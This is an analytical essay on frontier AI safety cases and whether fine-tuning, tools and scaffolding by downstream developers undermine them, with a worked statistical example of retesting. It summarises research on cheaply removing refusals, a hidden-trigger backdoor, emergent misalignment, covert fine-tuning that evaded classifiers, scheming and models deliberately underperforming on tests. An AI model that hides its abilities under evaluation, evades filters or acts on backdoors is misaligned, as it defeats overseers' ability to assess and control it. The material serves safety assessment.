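Feakins, Habli and Morgan, who come from the older tradition of safety engineering, argue in *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (2026) that frontier AI safety cases have left out much of what made the original safety cases useful. If they are right, the record of safety cases in aviation or nuclear power is no reason to trust one for a language model. That record is also thin. Buhl and colleagues acknowledge that there is little empirical evidence that safety cases work, although most practitioners believe they do.

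Their main complaint is that frontier AI safety cases rely mostly on tests of a finished model. In established industries, engineers begin the safety case when they begin the design and maintain it until they retire the system. Feakins and colleagues point out that an aircraft engine is safe because of engineering decisions throughout its development, not merely because it passed its tests. The engineers would also like to see arguments about earlier choices, such as what the developer removed from the training data to limit the model's knowledge of weapons.

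Knowing why a model is safe helps developers who modify it predict what would make it unsafe. If the safety case explains that a model does badly on a chemistry test because its developer filtered certain papers out of the training data, a downstream developer knows not to fine-tune it on those papers. If the safety case contains only the low score, the downstream developer has to modify the model first and test it afterwards.

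Buhl and colleagues had already recommended much of this. They want developers to sketch the safety case during development, then track after release whether its claims still hold and update it when, for example, a new jailbreak appears. Feakins and colleagues credit them for this but find the discussion brief. Anthropic did part of this for the September model, when it reviewed the claims about misalignment in its August risk report and stated which still held and where the evidence had weakened. But Anthropic had inside knowledge of both models, which a downstream developer doing the same exercise would lack.

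Feakins and colleagues also criticise how some of the arguments fit together. In the cyber template, the claim that the model poses no risk of novel attacks rests directly on evidence about monitoring and emergency plans, with no argument between them. Evidence of good monitoring supports a different claim, that the company would notice a novel attack and stop it. Goemans and colleagues explain their reasoning in the text, but if the template itself included this step, a start-up running the model on its own machines could see at once that it was relying on monitoring it did not have.

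Another objection is that frontier cases concentrate on catastrophes and leave out lesser harms, such as the psychological effects of a model that flatters its users. A narrow case is defensible if it states its limits, and Goemans and colleagues describe theirs as one component of a full safety case. They consider a complete case for a frontier model infeasible for now, and argue that even an imperfect one exposes disagreements. This is a fair defence of writing such cases, but a weaker one of letting somebody else rely on them, because the people best able to discuss the imperfections work for the upstream company.

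The worst outcome is what engineers call "paper safety", where a safety case exists to confirm a decision the company has already made. Critics said this of the safety case for Britain's Nimrod military aircraft. A downstream developer that relies on an upstream case could repeat the problem. The upstream company writes a confident case to justify its release, and the downstream developer attaches a page stating that nothing relevant has changed. Both documents might be accurate in what they state, even though nobody looked for a new danger.

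A downstream developer need not inherit every weakness of the upstream safety case. Buhl and colleagues say that frontier systems are so broad that it is virtually impossible to assess every scenario individually, and that future cases may have to cover specific applications instead. The pesticide supplier has a single product, so it can start building the part of the argument about harm to farmers when it begins its own design work.

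For chemical weapons, the supplier still relies on the upstream tests. If those were too easy or the testers gave up too soon, it will probably repeat the mistake when it runs the same tests on its fine-tuned version. Matching scores would then show only that its model is about as safe as one that nobody had tested properly.

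## Which modifications undermine the upstream safety case?

Most experiments on modified models measure refusals, because refusals are easy to count. Researchers send a model the same harmful requests before and after a change and compare the answers. Other experiments test for wider changes in behaviour or for new abilities. None of these experiments tests a safety case directly, so a downstream developer still has to work out which assumption of the upstream case each result affects.

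### Refusals after ordinary fine-tuning

*Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety* (2023) tested whether a well-meaning customer could weaken a model's refusals by accident. Qi, Zeng and colleagues fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo and Meta's Llama-2-7b-Chat on Alpaca and Dolly, two widely used public collections of instructions and answers. They also trained the Llama model on LLaVA-Instruct, which teaches a model to discuss images. Each training run used one pass through one dataset. They sent each resulting model 330 harmful requests, 30 from each of 11 categories that Meta's or OpenAI's usage policies prohibit. GPT-4 scored the answers from 1 to 5, and the table gives the share that received the worst score.

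| Model | Training data | Before fine-tuning | After fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | Alpaca | 5.5% | 31.8% |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | Dolly | 4.5% | 23.9% |
| Llama-2-7b-Chat | Alpaca | 0.3% | 16.1% |
| Llama-2-7b-Chat | Dolly | 0.6% | 12.1% |
| Llama-2-7b-Chat | LLaVA-Instruct | 0% | 18.8% |

After training on Alpaca, GPT-3.5 Turbo gave about 105 answers of the worst kind, up from about 18. The Llama results come from the officially recommended settings, and more aggressive settings generally did more damage. Refusals of requests involving malware, fraud, economic harm and political campaigning were consistently among the weakest, so a developer that retests only one or two categories could easily miss the problem.

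Both models are now old, but the weakness persists. *When Safety Routing Breaks* (Guo, Chen and colleagues, 2026) found that fine-tuning on 100 harmless examples can be enough to make refusals collapse while only mildly reducing the model's general usefulness. A customer who only checks that the product still works would notice very little. *Benign Fine-Tuning Breaks Safety Alignment in Audio LLMs* (2026) extends the finding to models that take audio input.

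Guo and colleagues think that fine-tuning leaves the model's internal representation of harmful requests intact but disrupts the pathway that turns it into a refusal. This would explain why, in their experiments, a few safety examples could restore the refusals. Qi and colleagues had less success with a similar remedy. When they mixed between 250 and 1,000 safety examples into the Alpaca data, GPT-3.5 Turbo's rate of worst answers fell from 31.8% to about 20%, still well above the original 5.5%. A downstream developer should therefore try this repair but must test whether it worked.

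Fine-tuning can make a model less safe even when the data is harmless, so an upstream company that offers fine-tuning cannot solve the problem by screening its customers' data for harmful content. Researchers disagree about why harmless data does this damage. *From Parameter Dynamics to Risk Scoring* (2026) reviews several explanations, including that safety training mainly affects the first few words of an answer, and that the damage depends on how similar the new data is to the safety training data. Until researchers settle this, a developer can learn more by testing the fine-tuned model than by reading its training examples.

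Counting refusals can still be misleading. In *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency* (2025), researchers fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4o-mini, which continued to refuse many harmful requests. But when the version trained on Dolly did answer, it sometimes produced abuse that the original had not, including a death threat. Harmfulness scores also varied between runs when the researchers fine-tuned models five times in nearly the same way. So if the pesticide supplier retrains its model every month, it can't assume that one version's test results hold for the next.

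A developer that wants to remove refusals can do so cheaply. Qi and colleagues spent less than $0.20 on OpenAI's fine-tuning service to get GPT-3.5 Turbo to give the most harmful kind of answer to 88.8% of their test requests. They also produced a version that looked almost as safe as the original in the ordinary test, where it gave such answers to 4.2% of requests, but the rate rose to 63.3% when the requests contained a hidden trigger. A developer who builds on a model that a stranger has modified therefore can't rule out tampering by running a standard test.

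In a policy brief on this research, Stanford HAI (2024) concluded that fine-tuning services bring the risks of closed models closer to those of open ones. Some gap remains because a company that hosts the model can still filter its answers. If a safety case relies on both refusals and filters, ordinary fine-tuning through an API may therefore remove many of the refusals but leave the filters in place. If the case's estimate of the remaining risk depends on refusals stopping most harmful requests before they reach the filters, that estimate is no longer valid.

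### Narrow training, broad misbehaviour

Fine-tuning can also make a model give harmful answers to people who asked for nothing harmful. In *Training large language models on narrow tasks can lead to broad misalignment*, Betley, Warncke and colleagues (2026) trained GPT-4o to write insecure code. The resulting model also gave misaligned answers on subjects unrelated to code, such as claiming that AI should enslave humans. Researchers call this effect emergent misalignment. According to *人工知能*, Nature Asia's Japanese summary of the paper, the model wrote insecure code more than 80% of the time and gave misaligned answers to about 20% of a selected set of unrelated questions, whereas the original model gave none.

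The apparent purpose of the training examples seems to matter as much as their content. In an earlier paper, Betley and colleagues' *Emergent Misalignment*, the effect did not appear when the researchers presented the insecure code as material for teaching security. The examples also need not involve code. *Alignment Pretraining* (2026) describes the same effect after fine-tuning on bad medical advice, risky financial advice and advice about extreme sports. The pesticide supplier could conceivably cause it by training on old forum posts in which farmers tell each other to ignore safety labels. The supplier would expect bad advice about pesticides at worst, and would probably not think to test its model's answers to questions about money or politics.

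The upstream developer may be unable to prevent fine-tuning from making a model misaligned. *Alignment Pretraining* compares four models whose initial training data differed in its content about AI. Some misbehaved much less than others at first, but all four became misaligned after fine-tuning on each of three datasets of bad advice. An upstream safety case that relies on the original model's good behaviour, even behaviour trained in from the start, is therefore weak evidence about a version fine-tuned on such data.

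Researchers disagree about how often this happens. *Overtrained, Not Misaligned* (2026) reports consistent emergent misalignment in only 2 of 12 open models, with larger models more susceptible. The models usually learned the intended task before they began to misbehave, so in most cases researchers could avoid the problem by stopping training early and still keep over 90% of the improvement on the task. For customers whose fine-tuning service does not let them see intermediate versions, training more slowly is an alternative. It removed 76.5% of the misalignment and preserved 97.7% of task performance. If these results hold up, a competent firm can avoid most of the danger with little loss of task performance.

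Part of the disagreement may be about measurement. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) notes that reported rates of misalignment depend strongly on which questions researchers ask. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (2026) criticises safety tests that score only the fine-tuned model, because such tests cannot separate what fine-tuning changed from faults the model already had. Its benchmark compares each fine-tuned model with the original model on eight kinds of misbehaviour, and pairs each harmful dataset with a harmless one of the same type. A downstream developer needs this kind of comparison because its duty depends largely on what it changed.

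The persona paper also offers some evidence on how the effect arises, tracing it to a pattern of internal activity already present before fine-tuning. When the researchers blocked this pattern throughout training, the rate of broad misalignment fell from 27.7% to zero. When they added it to a model that had not been fine-tuned, misalignment rose to as much as 45.4%. Editing the weights after training left the tendency in place. This is a reason to monitor a model during fine-tuning instead of relying on repairs afterwards, although blocking the pattern requires access to model internals that an API customer lacks.

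Misalignment can even pass from one model to another through data that looks meaningless. In *Language models transmit behavioural traits through hidden signals in data*, researchers trained OpenAI's GPT-4.1 on the insecure code and had it generate sequences of numbers. Training another model on these numbers could make that model misaligned too, even after the researchers removed numbers with sinister associations, such as 666. Many developers fine-tune on text that other models have written. To know whether such text is safe to use, they may need to know which model produced it and how it had been modified.

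### How much capability a modification can add

An inability argument does not depend on refusals, so none of these results necessarily affects it. It fails if a modification lets the model do something that the upstream testers found it couldn't. Modifications improve models on many different tests, and a gain of five points on one test may mean more than a gain of ten on another. Davidson, Denain and colleagues (2023), in *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining*, therefore convert such gains into a common unit, the compute-equivalent gain. This is the factor by which a developer would have had to increase the original training compute to get the same improvement:

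compute-equivalent gain = C′ / C

Here *C* is the computing power used to train the original model, and *C′* is the amount needed to train an unmodified model that performs as well as the modified one. For example, researchers taught Toolformer, a fairly small model, to use a calculator, a search engine and other tools. It then beat GPT-3, which had taken about 20 times as much computing power to train, on questions about facts, arithmetic and dates. The gain on those questions was therefore more than 20.

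Davidson and colleagues used other researchers' published results to calculate how much extra training compute would match the performance gain from each modification. Most of the modifications matched more than a fivefold increase, and some more than a twentyfold increase. They include cheap fine-tuning and modifications that require no training but make the model more expensive to run.

| Modification | Compute-equivalent gain | One-time cost (share of original training compute) | Running cost (multiple of the original) |
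|---|---|---|---|
| Training the model to use a web browser | Over 13 on a question-answering test | About 0.01% | 1 |
| Prompting it to reason step by step | Over 9 on many tests | None | 10 |
| Agent scaffolding | Over 10 on a coding test | None | About 80 |
| Generating 100 answers and choosing the best | Over 26 on a mathematics test | About 0.05% | 200 |
| Fine-tuning on carefully cleaned science data | About 5 on science tests, over 67 on mathematics tests | About 10% | 1 |

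A legal threshold based on the computing power used for a modification would miss most of the changes in the table. The consultancy that builds a research agent might do no training, yet improve performance on some tasks as much as if the upstream company had trained the model with ten times the computing power.

The figures are a much poorer guide to danger. Davidson and colleagues have little confidence in any single estimate and warn that a fivefold gain on one test does not make the model as useful overall as five times the training would. Teaching a model to use a calculator improves its arithmetic but would do little to help somebody make a weapon. *Forecasting future gains due to post training enhancements*, a preliminary analysis connected with the safety organisation SaferAI, ran into problems with the measure. It recommends testing directly how modifications affect dangerous capabilities,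 and how well several modifications work together. Both tests would be more useful to a regulator than another average across ordinary benchmarks.

The estimates also predate the current generation of reasoning models and agents. Upstream developers now make many of these modifications themselves. OpenAI trained gpt-oss to reason at length and browse the web before releasing its weights in 2025, so a customer who adds a browser may gain less than the table suggests. But Davidson and colleagues point out that many modifications work only once a model is large enough. A scaffold that didn't help last year's model might help this year's, so the upstream developer has to repeat its tests with each new model.

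### Testing the worst case before release

An upstream developer can test how dangerous others could make its model by trying to make it dangerous itself. In *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025) did this with gpt-oss-120b before OpenAI released the weights. They assumed an attacker with strong technical skills, specialised data and a computing budget in the millions of dollars, but unable to train a comparable model from scratch. After further training, the model refused almost no harmful requests and performed as well as before on general science questions. They then trained it on biology tasks with access to a web browser, and on 264 hacking exercises with the tools that security testers use.

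In biology, the modified gpt-oss improved substantially on many tests, partly because it had stopped refusing to answer. The researchers compared it with o3, a closed model that OpenAI had judged to be below its "High" threshold for biological risk. The modified gpt-oss beat o3 by one point on one internal test and did worse on all the others. In outside tests by SecureBio, a non-profit that studies biological threats, the two performed about equally on average. The modified model found fewer errors in laboratory protocols than human experts did.

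The cybersecurity training achieved much less. The model's score on professional-level exercises rose by no more than the margin of error, and it could not complete any of the simulated network attacks without hints. It failed mostly because of general weaknesses, such as misjudging time limits or abandoning a promising approach too early, and more hacking practice didn't correct them. The team also tried different training data and let the model choose between several next steps, but none of this added more than four percentage points. OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) reports that the company's Safety Advisory Group reviewed the work and concluded that the modified model had not reached the High level in either field.

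This is useful evidence for downstream developers. A university that fine-tunes gpt-oss on ordinary biology papers has far less money and expertise than OpenAI's team had, so it can reasonably argue that its model is unlikely to be more dangerous than the one OpenAI deliberately tried to make dangerous. It could not argue this if OpenAI had tested only the released version, which scored zero on one of the biology tests because it refused to answer.

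However, Wallace and colleagues acknowledge that they may not have found the model's full potential. Their training sets were small and contained no examples of real, previously unknown software vulnerabilities. They used simple scaffolding, although other researchers have done better by dividing the work between several agents. They did not restore the biology texts that OpenAI had filtered out of the original training data, or combine gpt-oss with other models. A downstream developer that takes any of these further steps goes beyond what the test covered, even if its purpose is legitimate.

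The test also covered only two kinds of harm, so a hospital cannot use it to determine whether fine-tuning has made the model's medical advice worse or made the model broadly misaligned. OpenAI based its case for release partly on the claim that gpt-oss added little to the biological risk from other open models already available. Wallace and colleagues warn that a series of releases could each pass such a comparison while together pushing capabilities to a dangerous level. Risk would then accumulate across upstream developers' releases, as it did across the three firms that each added 1.4 units.

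### Weights that resist retraining

An upstream safety case would be easier to rely on if downstream developers could not undo what it depends on. Researchers have tried for years to train models that others cannot easily retrain to be dangerous, but these safeguards have generally failed within several hundred steps of further training. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) tried instead to keep dangerous knowledge out of the model. They removed documents containing terms associated with biological threats from the training data, then trained models with 6.9 billion parameters from scratch. Their strictest filter removed between 8% and 9% of the documents, and the filtered models did as well on unrelated tests as models trained on unfiltered data.

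The researchers then tried to teach the filtered models the missing material. The models resisted up to 10,000 steps of training on about 300 million tokens (words or parts of words), over ten times as much as the best safeguards added after training could withstand. Fine-tuning on ordinary Wikipedia text did not increase their knowledge of biological threats either. The same fine-tuning quickly undid circuit breaking, a method that scrambles a model's internal processing of dangerous material. Fine-tuning on harmless data is therefore more likely to undermine an upstream safety case if the case relies on suppressing the model's dangerous knowledge than if it relies on the model lacking that knowledge.

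OpenAI got a less encouraging result when it roughly halved several biology datasets before training gpt-oss. The model did about as well on biology as would be expected without the cut. The two results are compatible, since a model can learn a fact from half the documents that contain it, but not if all of them are removed. They suggest that a safety case should specify how thoroughly the developer filtered the data.

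Filtering also fails when the missing information is supplied to the model, which requires no change to the weights. When O'Brien and colleagues gave the filtered models a passage containing the answer, the models could use it. A search tool could supply such passages, so the consultancy's agent might regain much of what the filter withheld. O'Brien and colleagues reply that people could use the same search tool without the model, which limits how much the model adds. Their argument is fair for looking up single facts, but weaker for an agent that finds and combines many documents for somebody who would not understand them. Circuit breaking made it harder for the models to use supplied passages, but no defence held when the researchers combined fine-tuning with supplied information.

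The filtered models were also small and far from the state of the art, and the tests used fairly harmless questions as a stand-in for dangerous knowledge. O'Brien and colleagues concede that 10,000 steps is not much for someone who already has the equipment. They expect good training data to be the greater obstacle, since the public dataset and tests they used cost over $200,000 to create. A pharmaceutical company might already own data of that quality.

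### Harmless modifications and documented harm

Many modifications do not damage a safety case. Ten of the 12 models in *Overtrained, Not Misaligned* showed no consistent emergent misalignment, even though researchers had chosen the training data to provoke it. A model that is given a calculator or taught a company's product names may be used for months without harm, provided that it still refuses harmful requests. Other changes reduce risk, such as training that restores weakened refusals or limiting a product to a narrow range of questions. OpenAI's specialists could barely improve gpt-oss at hacking when they tried, so most customers are unlikely to do it by accident.

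The experiments also measure harm only indirectly. In the study by Qi and colleagues, prohibited campaign material could get the same worst score as help with malware. A rise from 5.5% to 31.8% is a serious deterioration, but it does not mean that the risk of a catastrophe rose almost sixfold. The answers might be wrong, or might contain only what a search engine would have found. A safety case about chemical weapons needs evidence on whether the newly available answers would help somebody make one.

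Evidence of actual harm would help settle how much this matters, but Williams and colleagues found very little in 2025. They note that some upstream developers disclaim liability for what others do to their models, which suggests that these companies take the possibility of harm seriously but does not show that anyone has been hurt.

Testing the models that people publish would at least show how many have lost their safeguards. *Safety Direction Adapter* (2026) tests some fine-tuned models from Hugging Face, including ones for coding and cybersecurity. But it considered only models with one to two billion parameters and favoured those with good documentation. It also deliberately included some whose makers had intentionally removed the refusals. The sample can therefore show how particular models fail, but not what share of the millions on the site would fail the same tests.

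## How can a downstream developer show that its model stays within the upstream case?

Williams and colleagues do not describe how a downstream developer would check that its model is within the bounds of the upstream case. Buhl and colleagues mention downstream developers among the readers who might use the scope of a safety case to avoid unsafe uses. If the upstream developer has written that scope carefully, such a reader could work through five steps:

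1. Identify the version of the original model and the configuration that the case covers, including safeguards, tools, users and monitoring.
2. List the assumptions on which the argument depends.
3. Mark every assumption that the modification could affect.
4. Retest the marked assumptions on the modified model, under the conditions that the case specifies.
5. If they all hold, record the results and rely on the upstream case. If one fails, or the results are unclear, write a supplementary case for what has changed, add safeguards, or restrict who can use the model and for what. If none of these is enough, do not release the model.

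Sometimes the first step is enough to show that a developer cannot simply rely on the upstream case. For example, if a start-up downloads a model's weights but the safety case covers only the hosted version, the case does not cover the start-up's use. The start-up can then go straight to the alternatives in the last step.

The third step is the easiest to get wrong, because a developer tends to mark only what it meant to change. The pesticide supplier would mark chemistry. But fine-tuning on harmless data can weaken refusals, so the supplier should mark refusals too, whatever its training examples contain. A cautious default is to mark every assumption unless there is a specific reason to clear it. For example, the supplier can clear refusals if the upstream case is an inability argument. Williams and colleagues mention a possible legal exemption for developers who alter the safeguards of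 a model that is safe without them.

### What an API customer can do

Both kinds of developer need to read the case, or at least its assumptions and limits. After that, their positions differ considerably.

| Step | Developer with the weights | Developer with API access only |
|---|---|---|
| Identify the version | Can check which file it downloaded | Depends on the upstream developer to state which version is running and keep it unchanged |
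| List the assumptions | Can do this from the case | Can do this from the case, but cannot inspect the safeguards it describes |
| Mark what has changed | Knows its own changes, and must also mark everything that ran on upstream servers | Knows its data, tools and users, but has to ask whether filters and monitoring cover fine-tuned models |
| Retest | Can run any test it can afford, including on a version without refusals | Can test the finished product, but usually not the model without its filters |
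| Decide | Can retrain, install filters, restrict users or withdraw | Can change its training examples, add checks of its own, restrict users or withdraw, but cannot repair upstream safeguards |

Retesting through an API can give a falsely reassuring result. Suppose the upstream developer measured the model's hacking ability with the filters off and based its limit on that measurement. If a downstream developer sends the same tasks through the API, the filters may block many of them. The modified model would then get a low score that isn't comparable with the limit. Several hundred hacking tasks from one account also look like misuse, and the upstream developer might close the account.

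The simplest solution is for the upstream developer to run the test, since it already hosts the fine-tuned model and has the test set up. The customer would still have to choose which other assumptions to check, because the upstream developer may know nothing about the customer's tools or users.

### Modular cases and assumptions

Engineers who build systems from other companies' components face a similar problem. *A modular risk concept for complex systems* (McGeorge and Glomsrud, 2025) describes a project to assure a self-navigating ferry. The team first tried to write a single assurance case for the ferry's navigation, but this was impractical because the argument had too many parts and dependencies, and the companies that shared responsibility did not necessarily want to disclose all their details to each other. The team therefore divided the argument into modules.

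Each module concerns a contract, which consists of a guarantee *G* and the assumptions *A* under which a component provides it. The component satisfies the contract if

A ⇒ G

meaning that the guarantee holds whenever all the assumptions do. Engineers call this assume-guarantee reasoning. On the ferry, one component guarantees data about obstacles. The planning system assumes that it receives those data, and guarantees a safe next position. A third component guarantees to move the ferry there.

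The full case has one module for each contract and another for each link between components. To assess a contract, the reviewer asks whether the guarantee could fail even if every assumption is true. To assess a link, the reviewer asks whether one component could meet its guarantee and still leave the next component's assumption false. If so, someone has to improve the first component or redesign the second so that it needs less from the first. The ferry's positioning system was complicated, but because it had already been through assurance and had a good record, the team could use its guarantee without examining the thrusters and power supply again.

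The consultancy that builds scaffolding wants to treat its language model in the same way. The upstream module might guarantee that the model gives no significant help with chemical weapons, assuming the filters are on and the model cannot search the scientific literature. The consultancy hasn't changed the model, so it only has to show that these assumptions still hold. Its search tool makes the second one false. The consultancy can remove the tool or ask the upstream developer whether the guarantee can cover it.

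Few modules of this kind are available. Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions*, conclude that customers would benefit from component safety cases, but that frontier developers do not currently provide them. They studied a fictional company that wants an AI coding agent to write software for robots that work alongside people. They considered the risk of scheming, in which an AI covertly pursues its own goals. They used a safety case on scheming that Google DeepMind had published as a potential component case.

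In that exercise, Barrett and colleagues withdrew their case's inherited justification for code oversight. They also raised the problem of code in products the company had already shipped. An upstream developer may be able to switch off a dangerous model within hours, but that doesn't change the software in robots customers have already bought. If the upstream case assumes that withdrawing the model ends the danger, that assumption fails for this company even though it has modified nothing.

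A list of assumptions can also be incomplete. In *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems*, Lee, Zhu and colleagues (2026) reviewed 112 studies and developed patterns for arguments that developers can combine and update separately. But they stress that a model's behaviour depends on its prompts, tools, information sources and users' working habits, so nobody can assess its safety independently of the system around it. An upstream developer would have to anticipate all of these to write a complete set of assumptions. McGeorge and Glomsrud make the general point that a developer needs strong knowledge of the technology to be sure that no assumption is missing. That knowledge is still limited for language models.

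### When fine-tuning changes the component

Assume-guarantee reasoning fails in a more basic way when the downstream developer fine-tunes the model. Even if the pesticide supplier keeps every filter, tool and user restriction that the upstream case requires, so that all the assumptions remain true, the guarantee can still be false. The upstream evidence established A ⇒ G for the original weights, and the supplier has changed them. Similarly, a ferry operator who rewires the positioning system cannot rely on the manufacturer's guarantee, however closely it follows the operating instructions. McGeorge and Glomsrud discuss the ferry and robotaxis, but not customers who retrain a supplier's component.

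Their method still helps, because it separates a contract from the component that fulfils it. The fine-tuned model is a new component that might satisfy the old contract, but somebody has to produce new evidence that it does. To avoid repeating the whole safety case, the upstream developer could offer a guarantee that covers a family of modified models:

for every modified model M′ that passes tests T, if A holds, then G holds for M′

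The supplier would then have to show that its model passes the tests and that the assumptions hold. The upstream developer would have to show that passing the tests is enough, which is considerably harder than defending one model. It could fine-tune the model in many ways, then more thoroughly examine some of the versions that pass to see whether they are safe. A test that works well for the original may work badly for a modified version. For example, if a security firm trains the model on a kind of attack that the test omits, the model can become more dangerous while its score barely changes.

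Fine-tuning can also undermine a safeguard that nobody has changed. Williams and colleagues cite an experiment by Halawi and colleagues, who covertly fine-tuned GPT-4 through OpenAI's API to act on harmful instructions. They evaded both the checks on their training data and the classifiers that screened inputs and outputs. A well-meaning customer is unlikely to do this, but its model may still adopt vocabulary or formats that a filter handles badly. The customer should therefore test the model and the filter together.

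### A worked example

Suppose a security firm downloads a model and fine-tunes it on reports of past break-ins to help clients find weaknesses in their own networks. The upstream safety case covers the model as downloaded, and depends on its limited hacking ability and its refusal of plainly criminal requests. The risk threshold is a 30% success rate on a test of hacking tasks. The original model scored 12%, which leaves a buffer of 18 percentage points. The case permits modified models to score up to 20% and reserves the other 10 points for developments such as users building better scaffolding.

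The firm marks both hacking ability and refusals, because its training could affect either. It then gives the modified model 100 tasks with the tools, time limits and number of attempts that the upstream developer used. The model solves 17. This looks like a pass, but another 100 tasks of the same kind might have produced 14 successes, or 22. The firm needs a range of plausible values for the model's underlying success rate, and can calculate one with the Wilson interval:

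[p + z²/2n ± z√(p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n²)] / (1 + z²/n)

Here *p* is the proportion of tasks solved, *n* is the number of tasks, and *z* is 1.96 for 95% confidence. For 17 out of 100, the interval runs from 10.9% to 25.5%. The model's true rate could be above or below the limit, so the firm, which has the burden of proof, has not shown compliance. A one-sided bound, which limits only how high the rate might be, is about 24% and leads to the same conclusion.

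The firm then tests the model on 800 tasks, and it solves 136, which is 17% again. The interval is now 14.6% to 19.8%. Its upper end is below 20%, so the firm has shown that this assumption holds, though only narrowly. Two more successes would have taken the upper end just past the limit. The 800 tasks must also all be different. Running the original 100 eight times would give the firm a more precise score for those tasks, but little more information about how the model does on others.

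This is stricter than some published examples. To illustrate statistical reasoning, Lee and colleagues describe a system with an estimated risk score of 0.18 and treat it as acceptable because the score is below the threshold of 0.25. They give no confidence interval in that example, although they recommend using them elsewhere. By the same reasoning, the security firm could have stopped after 100 tasks.

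Lee and colleagues' pattern for model updates has a related weakness. It requires the developer to show no statistically significant deterioration since the previous version. If the original solved 12 out of 100 tasks and the modified model solved 22, the difference would not be significant at the 5% level in an ordinary two-sided test, even though 22% is above the firm's limit. A developer could therefore improve its chances of passing by testing less. Another of their patterns uses a better method, non-inferiority testing, in which the developer chooses a margin in advance and must show, with a stated level of confidence, that the new system is not worse by more than that margin. Any legal comparison between two models, such as the EU's "similarly safe or safer" test, raises the same issue.

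The hacking score doesn't measure refusals, so the firm tests them separately. The upstream case allows a modified model to comply with no more than 5% of a set of criminal requests. The firm's model complies with 31 of 500, or 6.2%. The firm adds examples of refusals to its training data and fine-tunes the model again. The new version complies with 12 of 500, or 2.4%, with a confidence interval of 1.4% to 4.1%, so it meets the requirement.

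However, repairing the refusals changed the model's weights. The result of 136 out of 800 came from a version the firm no longer plans to sell, so the firm has to repeat the hacking test before it can rely on the upstream case. It would have saved money by repairing the refusals first and running the test only on the final version.

### Buffers and the cost of testing

The number of tasks the firm needs depends mostly on how close its model is to the limit. If *L* is the limit, the Wilson interval falls entirely below it once *n* exceeds

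n = z² L(1 − L) / (L − p)²

With a limit of 20% and 95% confidence, this gives the following numbers.

| Observed score | Distance from the limit | Tasks needed |
|---|---|---|
| 12% | 8 points | About 100 |
| 15% | 5 points | About 250 |
| 17% | 3 points | About 680 |
| 19% | 1 point | About 6,100 |

These minimum task counts assume the firm has already observed its score, which it can't know when planning the test. If its model's true success rate is 17%, 800 tasks give it only slightly better than an even chance of passing, so it should plan for more. Finding enough tasks may be difficult. OpenAI's team used 264 hacking exercises when it tried to make gpt-oss more dangerous, and a small firm is unlikely to have several thousand. The firm also has to pay for the fine-tuning before it can find out whether the resulting model is within bounds.

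A generous buffer therefore saves downstream developers money, but the upstream developer has to add safeguards or restrict the model while its score is still some way below the threshold. Williams and colleagues report that some upstream developers, such as Google DeepMind, already include buffers in their capability assessments. These buffers help downstream developers little if the limit for modified models is too tight. If the limit were one point above the original score, downstream developers could comply in principle but would not be able to afford it.

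Percentage points are also a crude measure of danger. A rise from 12% to 20% may help an attacker little if the newly solved tasks are easy, but a lot if they are hard. The upstream developer could set a separate limit for each level of difficulty, though each level would need enough tasks to give a reliable score.

A firm could also abuse the statistics by repeating the test until its model passes. A model whose true rate is exactly 20% has a 2% to 3% chance of passing one test of 800 tasks. If the firm runs 20 separate tests and reports the best one, that chance rises to over a third. The firm should therefore decide on the test in advance and report every run. Lee and colleagues similarly recommend that when a safety case combines several measures, developers declare beforehand how they will combine them.

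A developer whose model stays within the limit may still have a duty to reduce risk. Buhl and colleagues describe an approach from other industries with three levels of risk. At the highest level, the company must not proceed, and at the lowest it doesn't have to do anything more. In between, it has to take every reasonable measure to reduce the risk. A regulator could apply the same idea to a modified model that scores just below the limit. The security firm could then release its model but would have to take inexpensive precautions, such as checking who its customers are.

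### Models that behave differently when tested

Adding more tasks does not help if the model performs differently in a test than in use. Sometimes the model refuses a task, so the security firm should count refusals separately from failures. If the firm has the weights, it can also test a version it has trained not to refuse.

More troublingly, a model could recognise the test and deliberately do badly. Buhl and colleagues warn that AI systems may strategically change their behaviour to pass evaluations. The firm could check for this in two ways, though neither is conclusive. It could disguise some tasks as ordinary client work and compare the scores. It could also train a copy briefly on similar tasks, since a sudden large improvement would suggest that the model already had the ability.

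Buhl and colleagues expect that safety cases may eventually have to rely on evidence about a model's internal workings or its training, which even the companies that built today's models do not understand well enough. An API customer cannot examine the internals, and a small firm with the weights probably wouldn't know what to look for. Both depend on the upstream developer's evidence, which concerns the original model. If the upstream argument relies heavily on the model being honest in tests, the upstream developer should say which kinds of fine-tuning, if any, leave that evidence valid.

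### Writing a supplementary case

A failed retest doesn't necessarily mean that the modified model is too dangerous to use. Suppose the security firm's model had solved 184 of the 800 tasks, or 23%, with an interval of 20.2% to 26.0%. It would be over the limit for modified models but still below the 30% threshold. The upstream developer kept the last 10 points in reserve partly because it couldn't know what users would add to the model. The firm may know this about its own customers, and could make the following argument:

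- The model's success rate on the hacking test is no higher than 26%, at 95% confidence.
- Customers use the model only through the firm's product, and cannot retrain it, add tools or build scaffolding around it.
- Only corporate security teams that the firm has vetted can use the product, and only on networks that they are authorised to test.
- The firm has retested refusals, and the remaining assumptions of the upstream case are unaffected for reasons that it gives one by one.

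Together, these claims would support the conclusion that the firm needs less of the reserve than the upstream developer assumed. A reviewer might object, for example, that a customer could steal the weights or that 26% leaves too little room for error. But the reviewer would have a short argument to examine, and most of the original case would still apply.

If the firm isn't confident in this argument, it can try to reduce the risk. *SafeGene* (2026) describes an add-on module that restores safety to fine-tuned models. The module is built once for a family of similar models, from the differences between a safe model and one that has lost its safeguards. A developer can then adjust it to each new fine-tuned version with a few examples. In the paper's experiments, fine-tuning raised the average success rate of attacks by 7.70%, and the module lowered it by 11.48% compared with the fine-tuned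 models. The module might repair the model's refusals, but it wouldn't reduce the model's hacking ability. Adding it also changes the model again, so the firm would have to repeat its tests with the module installed.

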